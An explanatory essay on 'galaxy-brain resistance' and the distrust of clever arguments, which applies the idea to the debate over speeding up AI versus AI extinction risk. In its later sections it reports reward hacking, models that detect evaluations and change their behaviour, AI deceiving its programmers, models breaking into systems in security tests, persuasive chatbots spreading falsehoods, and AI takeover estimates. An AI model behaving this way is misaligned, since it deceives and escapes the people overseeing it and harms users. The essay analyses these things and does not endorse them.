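# Galaxy-brain resistance: when to distrust clever arguments for extreme action on AI

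## What galaxy-brain resistance means and where the idea came from

The galaxy-brain resistance of a style of argument is how hard it is to abuse that style to justify something the speaker had already decided for other reasons. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, introduced the term in an essay of 7 November 2025. The essay covered cryptocurrency, politics and artificial intelligence, and some of its criticism was aimed at the reasons AI companies give for hurrying. Long before that, members of the rationalist community, a network of bloggers and readers that formed in the late 2000s around the aim of reasoning better, had warned one another that a clever person can build, or fall for, a persuasive case for nearly anything. The main forerunner of Buterin's idea is a 2013 essay by one of them, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander.

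The name comes from an internet meme that pairs pictures of increasingly large, bright brains with increasingly elaborate ideas. The meme was popular on Reddit from January 2017, according to Know Your Meme's *Galaxy Brain*. By the end of that year, people were using the phrase as an insult for a ridiculous idea that its author thinks is very clever, as Hathaway wrote in *Why 2017 was the year of the Galaxy Brain* (2017).

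### Buterin's definition

Buterin (2025), in *Galaxy brain resistance*, compares the property with falsifiability, the requirement that a scientific claim rule something out. A theory that fits every possible observation gives no information about what to expect. Buterin applies the same idea to arguments: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." The comparison is loose, because falsifiability concerns only a claim and the observations that might contradict it, while galaxy-brain resistance comes in degrees and also depends on how hard it would be for a motivated speaker to bend a style of argument to his purpose.

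Buterin's first example is a template for a cryptocurrency token sales pitch, with blanks for the industry. The founders claim to be building a decentralized marketplace that will change how customers in that industry deal with their providers. The token gives its holders a say in running the marketplace, and the founders claim it will be worth billions if the project captures even 1% of the market. A founder could fill in dog grooming or freight without changing anything else. The makers of Dentacoin, a real token that Buterin mentions later, advertised it as "The Blockchain Solution for the Global Dental Industry", and its market value once exceeded $1.8 billion.

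The founder could make the same pitch for a good product or a worthless one, so a buyer learns nothing about this product from hearing it. One percent of a large enough market is always a large sum, and the founder has given no reason to expect the project to reach even that modest-looking share.

Buterin's term "low-risk DeFi" shows the opposite quality. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, means financial services that run as programs on a blockchain, without a bank. In September 2025 Buterin proposed low-risk DeFi, meaning payments, savings and collateralized loans, as Ethereum's best potential source of revenue. DL News, in *Vitalik Buterin embraces 'low-risk DeFi' as key Ethereum revenue driver*, contrasted the proposal with years in which memecoins and other speculative products had propped up activity on the network. Buterin preferred "low-risk" to "good" because it rules some products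 out. The promoter of a heavily leveraged bet can always find some sense in which the bet is good for its users or for the world. It is much harder to call the bet low-risk, and if ordinary depositors then lose half their savings, everyone can see that the promoter was wrong.

The narrower label is harder to abuse, but it can still be stretched somewhat, so someone has to keep defining it. The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network's development, lists "honest assessments of what 'low-risk' actually means" among its aims in *commitment to defi* (2026), which suggests that people in the field do not yet agree on where the line falls.

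The political examples are worse than token sales. Buterin imagines a speaker who blames an ethnic minority for the country's troubles and proposes to remove it completely. The speaker admits that this would be grim. But he argues that if it made the economy grow even half a percentage point faster, the country would be twelve times richer in 500 years than it would otherwise have been, so sparing the minority would be an injustice to everyone born later. The arithmetic is about right, since an extra half a percent a year compounds to a factor of roughly 12 over 500 years. A philosophy student would instead ask for evidence that the removal would raise growth at all, or deny that later wealth can make up for such a crime.

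Buterin thinks this exercise misses how the argument came about. Such arguments, he writes, are "almost always not reasoning - they are rationalization". The speaker already hated the minority, or already owned the token and needed its price to rise, and went looking for reasons afterwards. Those reasons quiet the speaker's own better judgement and attract intelligent followers whom plain hatred or greed would put off. Refuting one step leaves the motive intact, so the speaker can replace that step with another. Hathaway had described something similar in 2017, people defending political positions with arguments they did not believe, though Buterin's speaker has often fooled himself as well.

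Buterin supports this claim with examples but gives no count of cases, so "almost always" is his impression. A conclusion can be true even if the person arguing for it has a bad motive. Someone who owns a token, for example, may be right that its price will rise. But the motive affects how much a listener can learn from the argument. If the owner would have made an equally good pitch for a worthless token, the listener can conclude very little from the quality of the pitch. Alexander had made much the same point twelve years earlier, having come to it as a listener.

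### Epistemic learned helplessness

Alexander published *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on his LiveJournal on 3 January 2013 and reposted it, slightly edited, on his later blog, Slate Star Codex, in June 2019. The title adapts a term from psychology. In 1967, as Maier and Seligman recount in *Learned Helplessness* (1976), Overmier and Seligman gave dogs electric shocks they could neither escape nor avoid, and found that the dogs later failed to escape shocks in a different situation where escape was possible. Alexander applies the idea to a person who has learned that trying to judge certain arguments does him no good, and so has stopped trying. He thinks this is often sensible.

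The essay begins with a friend of Alexander's in business, who complained that he could not find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments. Someone with this skill accepts the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. The friend said that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning, existed largely to find or create such people. (The 2019 version omits the hiring and the Center.) Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that creating such people would be a terrible idea. A valid argument can have false premises, so the skill is safe only for someone who can check the premises, and often the listener cannot.

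Alexander thought he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, until they could say only that his argument seemed to fit together but was still wrong. He thought experts who had spent their lives refining a case could do the same to him. As an example, he described reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* when he was young. The book proposed a drastic revision of the accepted chronology of ancient history, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had ever been so foolish. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and he went back and forth like this for several more rounds.

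Alexander stopped trusting Velikovsky's arguments after reading other cranks. Several were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, each had evidence that Alexander could not answer, and their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilization or to giant waves from a meteor strike. All of these theories had seemed practically proven, but at least some had to be false. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he chose to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was quite different from what historians think, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

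He defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning, the right way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. In Bayes' rule, you multiply the prior odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Alexander gives a strange theory a 1% chance and finds nine out of ten books of this kind convincing, whether they are true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so reading a convincing book should leave his estimate at 1%. If only three in ten false books convinced him, the ratio would be 3, and his estimate should rise to about 3%. His defence depends on the premise that, in this field, false arguments sound as good to him as true ones.

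Alexander does not think the premise always holds. He trusts his own reason in most cases, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should make a much larger exception, because otherwise any politician, dishonest businessman or smooth-talking lover could argue them into anything. He writes that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, or at least that it should be the last skill they learn, after all the skills that help them tell which ideas are correct. Even the cleverest people he knows ignore some arguments. He had never heard a coherent answer to the argument that we live in a computer simulation, or to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for, but he had also never met anyone who lived as though such arguments were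 right.

Alexander uses terrorists as an example, having read that they are disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many are engineers. He suggests that a very bright engineer may never have been badly misled by an argument too hard for him to evaluate, and so has never learned to be wary. Such an engineer accepts a good case for terrorism, while a warier person would say that you can prove anything with arguments and would not act on it. This is conjecture, and Alexander mentions other explanations for why many terrorists are engineers. He puts responsible doctors at the opposite extreme, because they ignore exciting new studies until many further studies and meta-analyses have confirmed them. He thinks they are right to do so, since he had heard an estimate that half or more of medical studies are wrong.

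He is glad that some people, unlike the doctors, never develop epistemic learned helplessness, but he is also glad that most people do. Those who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, he says, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, and talk about it until others begin to consider the possibility.

Several early readers disputed the premise. One, celandine13, said that judging strange claims was not so hard. She could see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and she could tell that a claim resting on five hypotheses was less likely than a claim resting on one. Another reader answered that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Chris Hallquist reported that when he followed the dispute between creationists and biologists through replies and counter-replies,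 it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander called that a special case, because he started out nearly certain of evolution and because biologists had rebutted creationists point by point. Historians rarely do this for pseudohistorians. The exchange supports a narrower version of his claim, that arguments are least reliable where nobody competent has answered them and the reader cannot run a simple test.

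A law student commenting on the 2019 repost added the example of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. The court's celebrated legal minds sided with the majority. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student thought wrong about nearly everything else, and he gave no reasons. The student allowed that Butler may just have been lucky. The case shows that someone can be right to resist a persuasive argument without offering a rebuttal, though one example picked in hindsight cannot show that stubbornness usually does better than argument.

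### Doubting arguments, judging styles and keeping rules

Buterin has acknowledged a general debt to Alexander. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), written to disagree with him about AI, Buterin says that Alexander's ideas on morality from the 2010s became a cornerstone of his own philosophy. Readers easily run the two men's warnings together, and just as easily confuse both with hard rules, limits on action that a person keeps even when an argument seems to show that breaking them would do good. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to start the rationalist community, defended such limits in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), on the ground that people who think they are acting for others often end up serving themselves.)

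The argument for removing a minority to make the country richer in 500 years shows how the three differ. A listener who follows Alexander gives it no weight even if he can't refute it, because he knows he has found false arguments just as convincing. A listener who follows Buterin asks what else the same style of argument could support, and sees that a speaker could justify almost any cruelty by promising a large enough benefit far enough in the future. Someone with a hard rule against killing innocent people would refuse to take part even if he came to believe every step of the argument.

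These responses don't always go together. Epistemic learned helplessness depends on the listener, since a historian of the Near East has good reason to examine Velikovsky's argument, while Alexander has good reason not to. It also protects whatever the listener already believed, including his mistakes. As Alexander points out, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird to people who grew up in certain circles. Galaxy-brain resistance is a property of the style of argument, whoever is listening, and a low rating does not make a conclusion false. Buterin rates appeals to the far future very low but says in the same passage that the long term is "really important". A hard rule doesn't require any change in belief. Buterin recommends hard rules as a way of deciding that is difficult to abuse, which may be why readers confuse them with galaxy-brain resistance. But someone can keep such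 a rule without distrusting arguments at all, and someone who distrusts arguments may have no rule to stop him from acting on a harmful idea he grew up with.

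## Whether a persuasive argument should be distrusted

How far a convincing argument should move a listener depends on how often people can make an equally convincing case for something false. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, and a certain style of argument produces a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false, so there will be convincing cases for 90 true claims and 7,920 false ones. A listener who hears a convincing case should therefore raise the estimate only to 90 in 8,010, or about 1.1%. If the style worked for just 5% of false claims, there would be convincing cases for 495 of them, and the estimate should rise to about 15%.

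The arguments may sound equally good to the listener in both situations. He needs to know how the style performs on false claims, which he can't learn from one argument. Even with the better style, the claim is probably false, which matters if the speaker wants him to do something drastic.

Those percentages are invented, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring real ones in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the last conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference that could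 easily be chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.93, so students could learn almost nothing about who was right from the fact that they had been persuaded.

The researchers had picked questions for that last conversation that the students felt unsure about. Across the four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people started out very confident in their own answers. This fits Alexander's view that arguments are least reliable in fields the listener knows little about. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust accurate chatbots far more often than inaccurate ones (67% versus 21% of the time). Without this feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right did no better. People who argue about the distant future or the end of the world rarely get such feedback.

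AI has also made it easier to argue convincingly for false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's opinions on British policy 4.6 points further, on a 100-point scale, than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, and it seems to have come from the number of checkable claims the AI could make. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Most of the effect faded, with a shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 after five to ten months.

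A listener learns more from an argument if the speaker can't or won't lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6.

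### Do clever people rationalize better?

Alexander worried about bright engineers who had never learned to be wary of arguments, and Buterin about elaborate reasons that win over intelligent followers. Many people go further and think that intelligence makes self-deception worse, because a clever person can find better excuses. The best-known evidence is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by Dan Kahan and colleagues. They divided 1,111 American adults into groups and showed some of them a small table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The untreated patients did better, with 84% improving against 75% of the treated ones, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the biggest number.

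The rest saw the same numbers presented as the effect on crime of banning concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column labels for some participants, so that the correct answer favoured the ban in only some cases. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when they dislike the answer it first seems to give.

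Later studies have not supported this. Emil Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the idea on a large probability sample of Americans in 2023. Neither found that political bias increased with numerical ability. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting the chatbot, but people who enjoy thinking are not necessarily good at it, and those who resist someone else's argument may not resist their own.

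There is little good evidence that clever people rationalize more than others. But they may rationalize just as much, which would be enough for Buterin's warning to apply, and they have no reason to assume that their intelligence protects them.

### Hard rules and good incentives

Yudkowsky's case for hard rules begins with self-distrust. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggested that humans evolved to seize power in the sincere belief that they were helping the tribe, and then to use it for their own benefit. He called this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a would-be usurper will feel that his coup is for everyone's good whether or not it is, so the feeling is poor evidence that the coup is justified. Yudkowsky wanted people to refuse to cheat their way to power even when it seemed certain to benefit others. He still judged actions by their consequences,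 but he thought that people who decide case by case whether the end justifies the means produce awful consequences, so they do better to follow a rule.

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) argues that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it seems right, because "it's far more likely that you've made a mistake". Suppose, for illustration, that robbing a bank would be for the best on one occasion in 10,000, and that a person wrongly concludes it would be on one occasion in 100. Then he is wrong about 99% of the times he reaches that conclusion, so he should refuse to rob the bank even when he can't find the error in his reasoning.

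His second reason applies even to people with pure motives. Some actions usually turn out well but occasionally end in a disaster that the person never considered. His main example was self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor.

Yudkowsky warned that if someone includes these dangers in his calculation and robbing the bank still comes out ahead, the second calculation may be as corrupt as the first. He had also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown ordinary ethics always wanted looser rules. If they had only been correcting honest mistakes, some of their corrections should have made the rules stricter.

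Yudkowsky did not think every mind needs such rules. He thought AIs with well-calibrated judgement and no tendency to be corrupted by power might rightly sacrifice one person to save five. But he wanted a hard rule for an unfinished AI whose aims might contain errors. If it ever decided that fooling its programmers was right, it should shut down without reconsidering.

Anthropic took a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which sets a few lines that Claude should never cross. If Claude meets a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one, including an argument it came up with itself, it should still refuse. It can discuss the argument openly and grant that it is interesting and plausible, because the rule limits only what Claude does.

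*[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance* summarizes Buterin's two recommended defences as having principles that override slick reasoning and avoiding incentives that would distort one's thinking. The second works earlier than the first. Someone who owns none of a token has no need to persuade himself that its price will rise, so he is less likely to argue against his own principles. Buterin applies the same thought to where AI safety researchers should work. It is hard to avoid bad incentives completely, though, because a person with no money at stake may still want to impress his friends or to have been right all along.

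Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, once endorsed the sort of bet that a hard rule would forbid. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning that he judged actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried was willing to, provided that the second Earth was one people would not have settled anyway.

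Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, because 51% of 2 is 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is up 22%, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. In that case there would be 1,024 Earths, which account for all of the average gain. A person who plays for long enough will almost certainly destroy everything, even though every round looks like a good bet.

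A rule against staking everyone's lives would have stopped Bankman-Fried before the first round. A listener can also reject the premise that two Earths are exactly twice as good as one. Bankman-Fried accepted both that premise and its conclusion, but many people would have taken the conclusion as a sign that the premise was wrong.

Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, returned to the exchange when Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud. Kaplan called him a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth, and said he had known his trading firm was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. An answer to a thought experiment can't prove that the same reasoning led to the fraud, but following the ordinary rule against using other people's money would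 have prevented it.

### Objections to distrust and to hard rules

People who distrust every striking argument will miss some important truths. Buck Shlegeris, in *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"* (2019), recalls that in the early 2010s he thought AI safety was a big deal and found the arguments against it stupid. Many more people later came to agree with him, but if he had waited for conventional wisdom to change, he would have lost years.

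But Shlegeris also says his own picture at the time was massively oversimplified. He expected someone to build a single AI that improved itself and took control, and he had not considered that progress might be slower or take another form. So although he was right that the critics were wrong, his own predictions were much less accurate. His case suggests that the best reply to the objection is that people should be freer to investigate a strange idea than to act on it. A claim with a 15% chance of being true can deserve years of research, and a person who investigates can still change his mind. When Costello and colleagues had the chatbot correct its own falsehoods in a second conversation, participants ended up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. A person can recover in this way only if he has not already done something he can't undo.

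The label "galaxy-brained" would itself do badly on Buterin's test, because anyone can apply it to an argument to avoid answering it. Buterin rates appeals to the long term very low, and they have justified financial bubbles and useless bridges, but he points out that nobody would build a road without them. Someone who uses the label should have to show that the same style of argument supports a plainly false conclusion about as well. Otherwise they have given no reason to doubt the argument. Showing this would establish only that the style is weak evidence, and the conclusion may have other support.

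People often attack an elaborate argument by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Yudkowsky warned in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this method can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction-market prices implied 74%.

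Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how strong a candidate Trump would look after winning the first four stages. The probability given to each stage has to assume that all the earlier ones have happened. People who multiply the probabilities of successive steps often forget that there may be other routes to the same result. They are also reluctant to call any step 95% likely, though ten steps at 95% each give about 60%, compared with about 11% for ten steps at 80%. A motivated sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by listing more steps.

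Several readers defended the method. One said the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time. Others complained that calling it a fallacy had let Yudkowsky dismiss someone's estimate without showing what was wrong with it. Critics make the same complaint about "galaxy-brained". Multiplying the probabilities is correct when each one takes account of the earlier steps, and it also gives the listener a useful check. If an argument needs all ten of its steps, their probabilities must average above 93% for the conclusion to be more likely than not, and the speaker should be able to explain why he is that sure of each.

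Another objection is that a suspect motive does not make an argument false. This is true, and the motive hardly matters when the listener can check every step, as in a mathematical proof. But a case for drastic action usually depends on which facts the speaker chose to mention. Motive matters there because the listener can't check for facts they have never heard of.

Bad arguments can also mislead by making a sound conclusion look wrong. Shlegeris remembers a few times when he wanted to do something weird and looked for the best arguments against it. They were all terrible, so he went ahead, and it turned out to be a bad idea. People often know from experience that something goes badly without being able to explain why. He now gives received wisdom some weight, though not decisive weight, even when its defenders argue for it badly.

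The hardest objection to answer is that someone must still choose the rule with the same unreliable mind. Yudkowsky was unsure whether any rule should hold in every situation. In *Ethical Injunctions* he describes how Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry during the Second World War to sink its cargo of heavy water, which Germany wanted for its atomic research. A watchman found them but let them stay because Haukelid told him they were fleeing the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning the watchman but decided that this might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. He still could not criticize what Haukelid did, even though his own rule against killing an innocent person who has helped you seems to forbid it.

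His best answer is that people should choose their rules before they are tempted, rather than wait and then ask whether they are wiser than their principles. Choosing early makes self-serving rules less likely, because people don't yet know which of their future wishes a rule will frustrate and so have less reason to bend it. They can also draw on what happened to others who made exceptions. But they can still choose a bad rule by honest mistake, and the mistake will be hard to correct if they have promised themselves to ignore good arguments against the rule.

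## Arguments for speeding AI up and arguments that it will kill everyone

Some people want companies to automate all work as fast as they can, and others want companies to stop before they build something that kills everyone. Each side accuses the other of rationalizing. On 7 November 2025, Buterin accused Mechanize, a company working to automate every job, of this. Less than three weeks later, Mechanize's founders made a similar accusation against Yudkowsky.

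### The inevitability argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and argue that barriers put in its way "only delay the inevitable". They point out that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminium without knowing of each other's work. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had cities on grids, a concept of zero and professional armies, despite more than 10,000 years of separate development. Barnett and his co-authors estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

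They know that people have stopped some technologies, but they say countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas, and that human cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, they expect bans to fail, as the US attempt to restrict strong encryption did in the 1990s. They put full automation in this group because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, while a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one.

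The examples suggest that if one inventor gives up, another will probably make the same thing before long. They show much less about what happens when governments and companies agree to wait. The founders' rule about bans is also hard to test, because whenever a ban works, they can say that the technology had a substitute or was slow to bring benefits. And a prediction that full automation will come eventually has no date by which it could be proved wrong.

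Replying to a tweet from the company, Buterin grants that full automation may be inevitable, but he objects to concluding that people should therefore hasten it. Everyone will die eventually, and nobody treats that as a reason to hurry. Anyone who makes money from something harmful can argue that it will happen anyway. An arms dealer, for example, can say that if he doesn't supply a dictator, somebody else will. This style of argument therefore has very little galaxy-brain resistance.

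The founders' essay is better than this, because they also argue that full automation is desirable. They say it could bring medical cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. If they are right, that is a good reason to hurry, and the inevitability argument adds little. The founders admit that people can delay AI, so the question is whether delay would do more harm than good. They count delayed cures as a harm, but the only benefit they consider is that human labour would stay relevant for longer. They don't consider that developers might use the time to make AI safer. They end by asking who wants to "help accelerate the inevitable" and saying that they are hiring software engineers.

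One of Buterin's three counterarguments is that a few people and businesses make a large share of the progress in AI, so progress would slow appreciably if one of them stopped. This is less convincing now that several frontier labs are close together and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. If the leading lab stops and its nearest rival is three months behind, the next advance comes about three months late. The delay would be much longer if the top few labs stopped together. Mechanize does not build frontier models, so its closing would probably matter less.

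Buterin also says that people make decisions collectively, so one company's refusal can set an example even if nobody follows it immediately. The effect of a refusal is harder to predict when competition is close. Labs that are nearly level would lose little ground to one another by stopping together, but any of them could take the lead by continuing alone. Buterin names no company whose example others followed. The best evidence for his claim comes from the founders of Mechanize, who agree that people stopped human cloning worldwide and have kept it stopped for about a generation.

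Finally, he argues that Mechanize has options besides racing or closing. It could build tools that automate part of a job and keep a person involved, which would lengthen the period when people and AI together do better than AI alone. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), a reply to Mechanize that Buterin links to, also argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. This is the strongest of Buterin's counterarguments because it doesn't depend on any lab having a large lead. The comparison with cleaning robots shows at most that full automation wins in the end, and Buterin is only asking for more time before it does.

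### Appeals to the far future

Both sides can make their case look stronger by counting people who are not yet born. This draws on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. Buterin quotes an estimate from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that if 8 billion people live in each century of the next 500 million years, the total will be forty quadrillion people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 40,000 lives on average. Nobody can measure so small a change, so anyone can claim it for almost any project.

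Buterin rates the galaxy-brain resistance of such arguments as very low because people can tell beautiful stories about what will happen in the distant future. He compares this to low interest rates, which let investors wait longer for returns, so many of them chase unrealistic stories until there is a crash. When rates are high, investors back only projects that will clearly make money soon.

His remedy is to prefer actions with a long record of delivering their claimed benefits. Education and economic growth have such a record. Mechanize's founders can fairly say that new machines have long made people richer, but no machine has yet replaced all human labour, so the record does not cover what they propose. People who want to halt AI have even less of a record to cite.

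Either side can reply that AI is different. Barnett and colleagues promise an age of invention that "has no precedent", and Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence, unlike cars or planes, has to be safe on the first try. Buterin admits that "we live in unprecedented times" is sometimes true, but adds that it is always easy to say. But both sides can make their case without appealing to the far future, since curing billions of people alive today would justify hurrying and the risk of killing them would justify stopping.

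### The argument for extinction

The best-known version of the doom argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, summarizes it chapter by chapter, and the main steps are these:

- Intelligence gave humans their power, and machines could have far more of it.
- Developers train AI systems and cannot read their motives well, so a system's goals will at best correlate with what the training rewarded, and they will be hard to predict.
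- A superintelligence with such goals would come into conflict with humanity and win.
- Engineers can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to win, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that could.

If a reader thinks each of the four steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 41% likely. At 95% each, it is about 81% likely. The claim in the book's title therefore requires near certainty about every step, but a reader much less confident than Yudkowsky could still be alarmed.

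In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to the argument that AI will kill everyone by asking for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers repeatedly trained these systems to sound friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of their goals. The founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, a suspicion that would fit anything the colleague did. Their objection is similar to Buterin's complaint about arguments that can justify anything.

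The comparison with the colleague is not quite fair. If his employer had punished him every time he didn't bring cookies, his coworkers would learn little about his character from the cookies, though they would still have no particular reason to suspect poison.

The founders also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that trained AIs will have equally surprising tastes. The founders reply that evolution can act only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, since someone who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

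One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that developers adjust all those parameters with a simple scoring formula and a standard update rule. Both would easily fit into DNA, the commenter argued, so developers' control is coarser than the founders suggest. Another commenter thought the dispute over alien motives was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

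The founders expect AI to gain power gradually and pass through a stage where, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. S.K. replies that no current model could survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by attacking them now. If that is right, there should be no plots against people yet, whether or not the doom argument is correct. That weakens the founders' best evidence without supporting Yudkowsky.

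Another reply to Mechanize, *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, reports that Barnett and Erdil find it suspicious that people worried about AI use so many different arguments to reach the same conclusion. Buterin would expect this of people who are rationalizing. The reply argues that any prediction about whether alignment will be easy is speculative, and that sceptics also disagree among themselves. But it accepts that the theory of existential risk is hard to falsify, describes current models as fairly well aligned, and asks the safety community for claims that outsiders can verify.

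### What the doom argument predicts

If training often produces aims that developers did not intend, we would expect AI systems to exploit flaws in how developers score them. They do, but researchers knew this before Yudkowsky wrote about AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Barnett and colleagues also accept that such behaviour is a real problem, so it can't settle their dispute with Yudkowsky.

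During security tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems. Suppose a reader gives the argument that AI will kill everyone a 10% chance of being right, and thinks such break-ins were 90% likely if it is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the reader's estimate should rise to about 14%. It should rise much more only if the reader had thought that ordinary, fixable carelessness was very unlikely to lead to break-ins.

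A better test would examine how models behave when they detect no signs that they are being evaluated. The founders of Mechanize expect developers to remove faults by patching them, while Yudkowsky expects the patches to fail once an AI is strong enough to resist. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, says models can already detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a patched model behaves well only when it detects signs of an evaluation, the patch hid the fault rather than removing it. Equally good behaviour without those signs would strengthen the founders' case. Researchers can make this comparison on today's models, though it will get harder as models become better at recognizing tests.

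In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He thinks the chance is about even if development goes as fast as possible. He considers it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would.

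Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover in the next year is nearer 10% than 1%. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if labs don't slow down. He wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He fears that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

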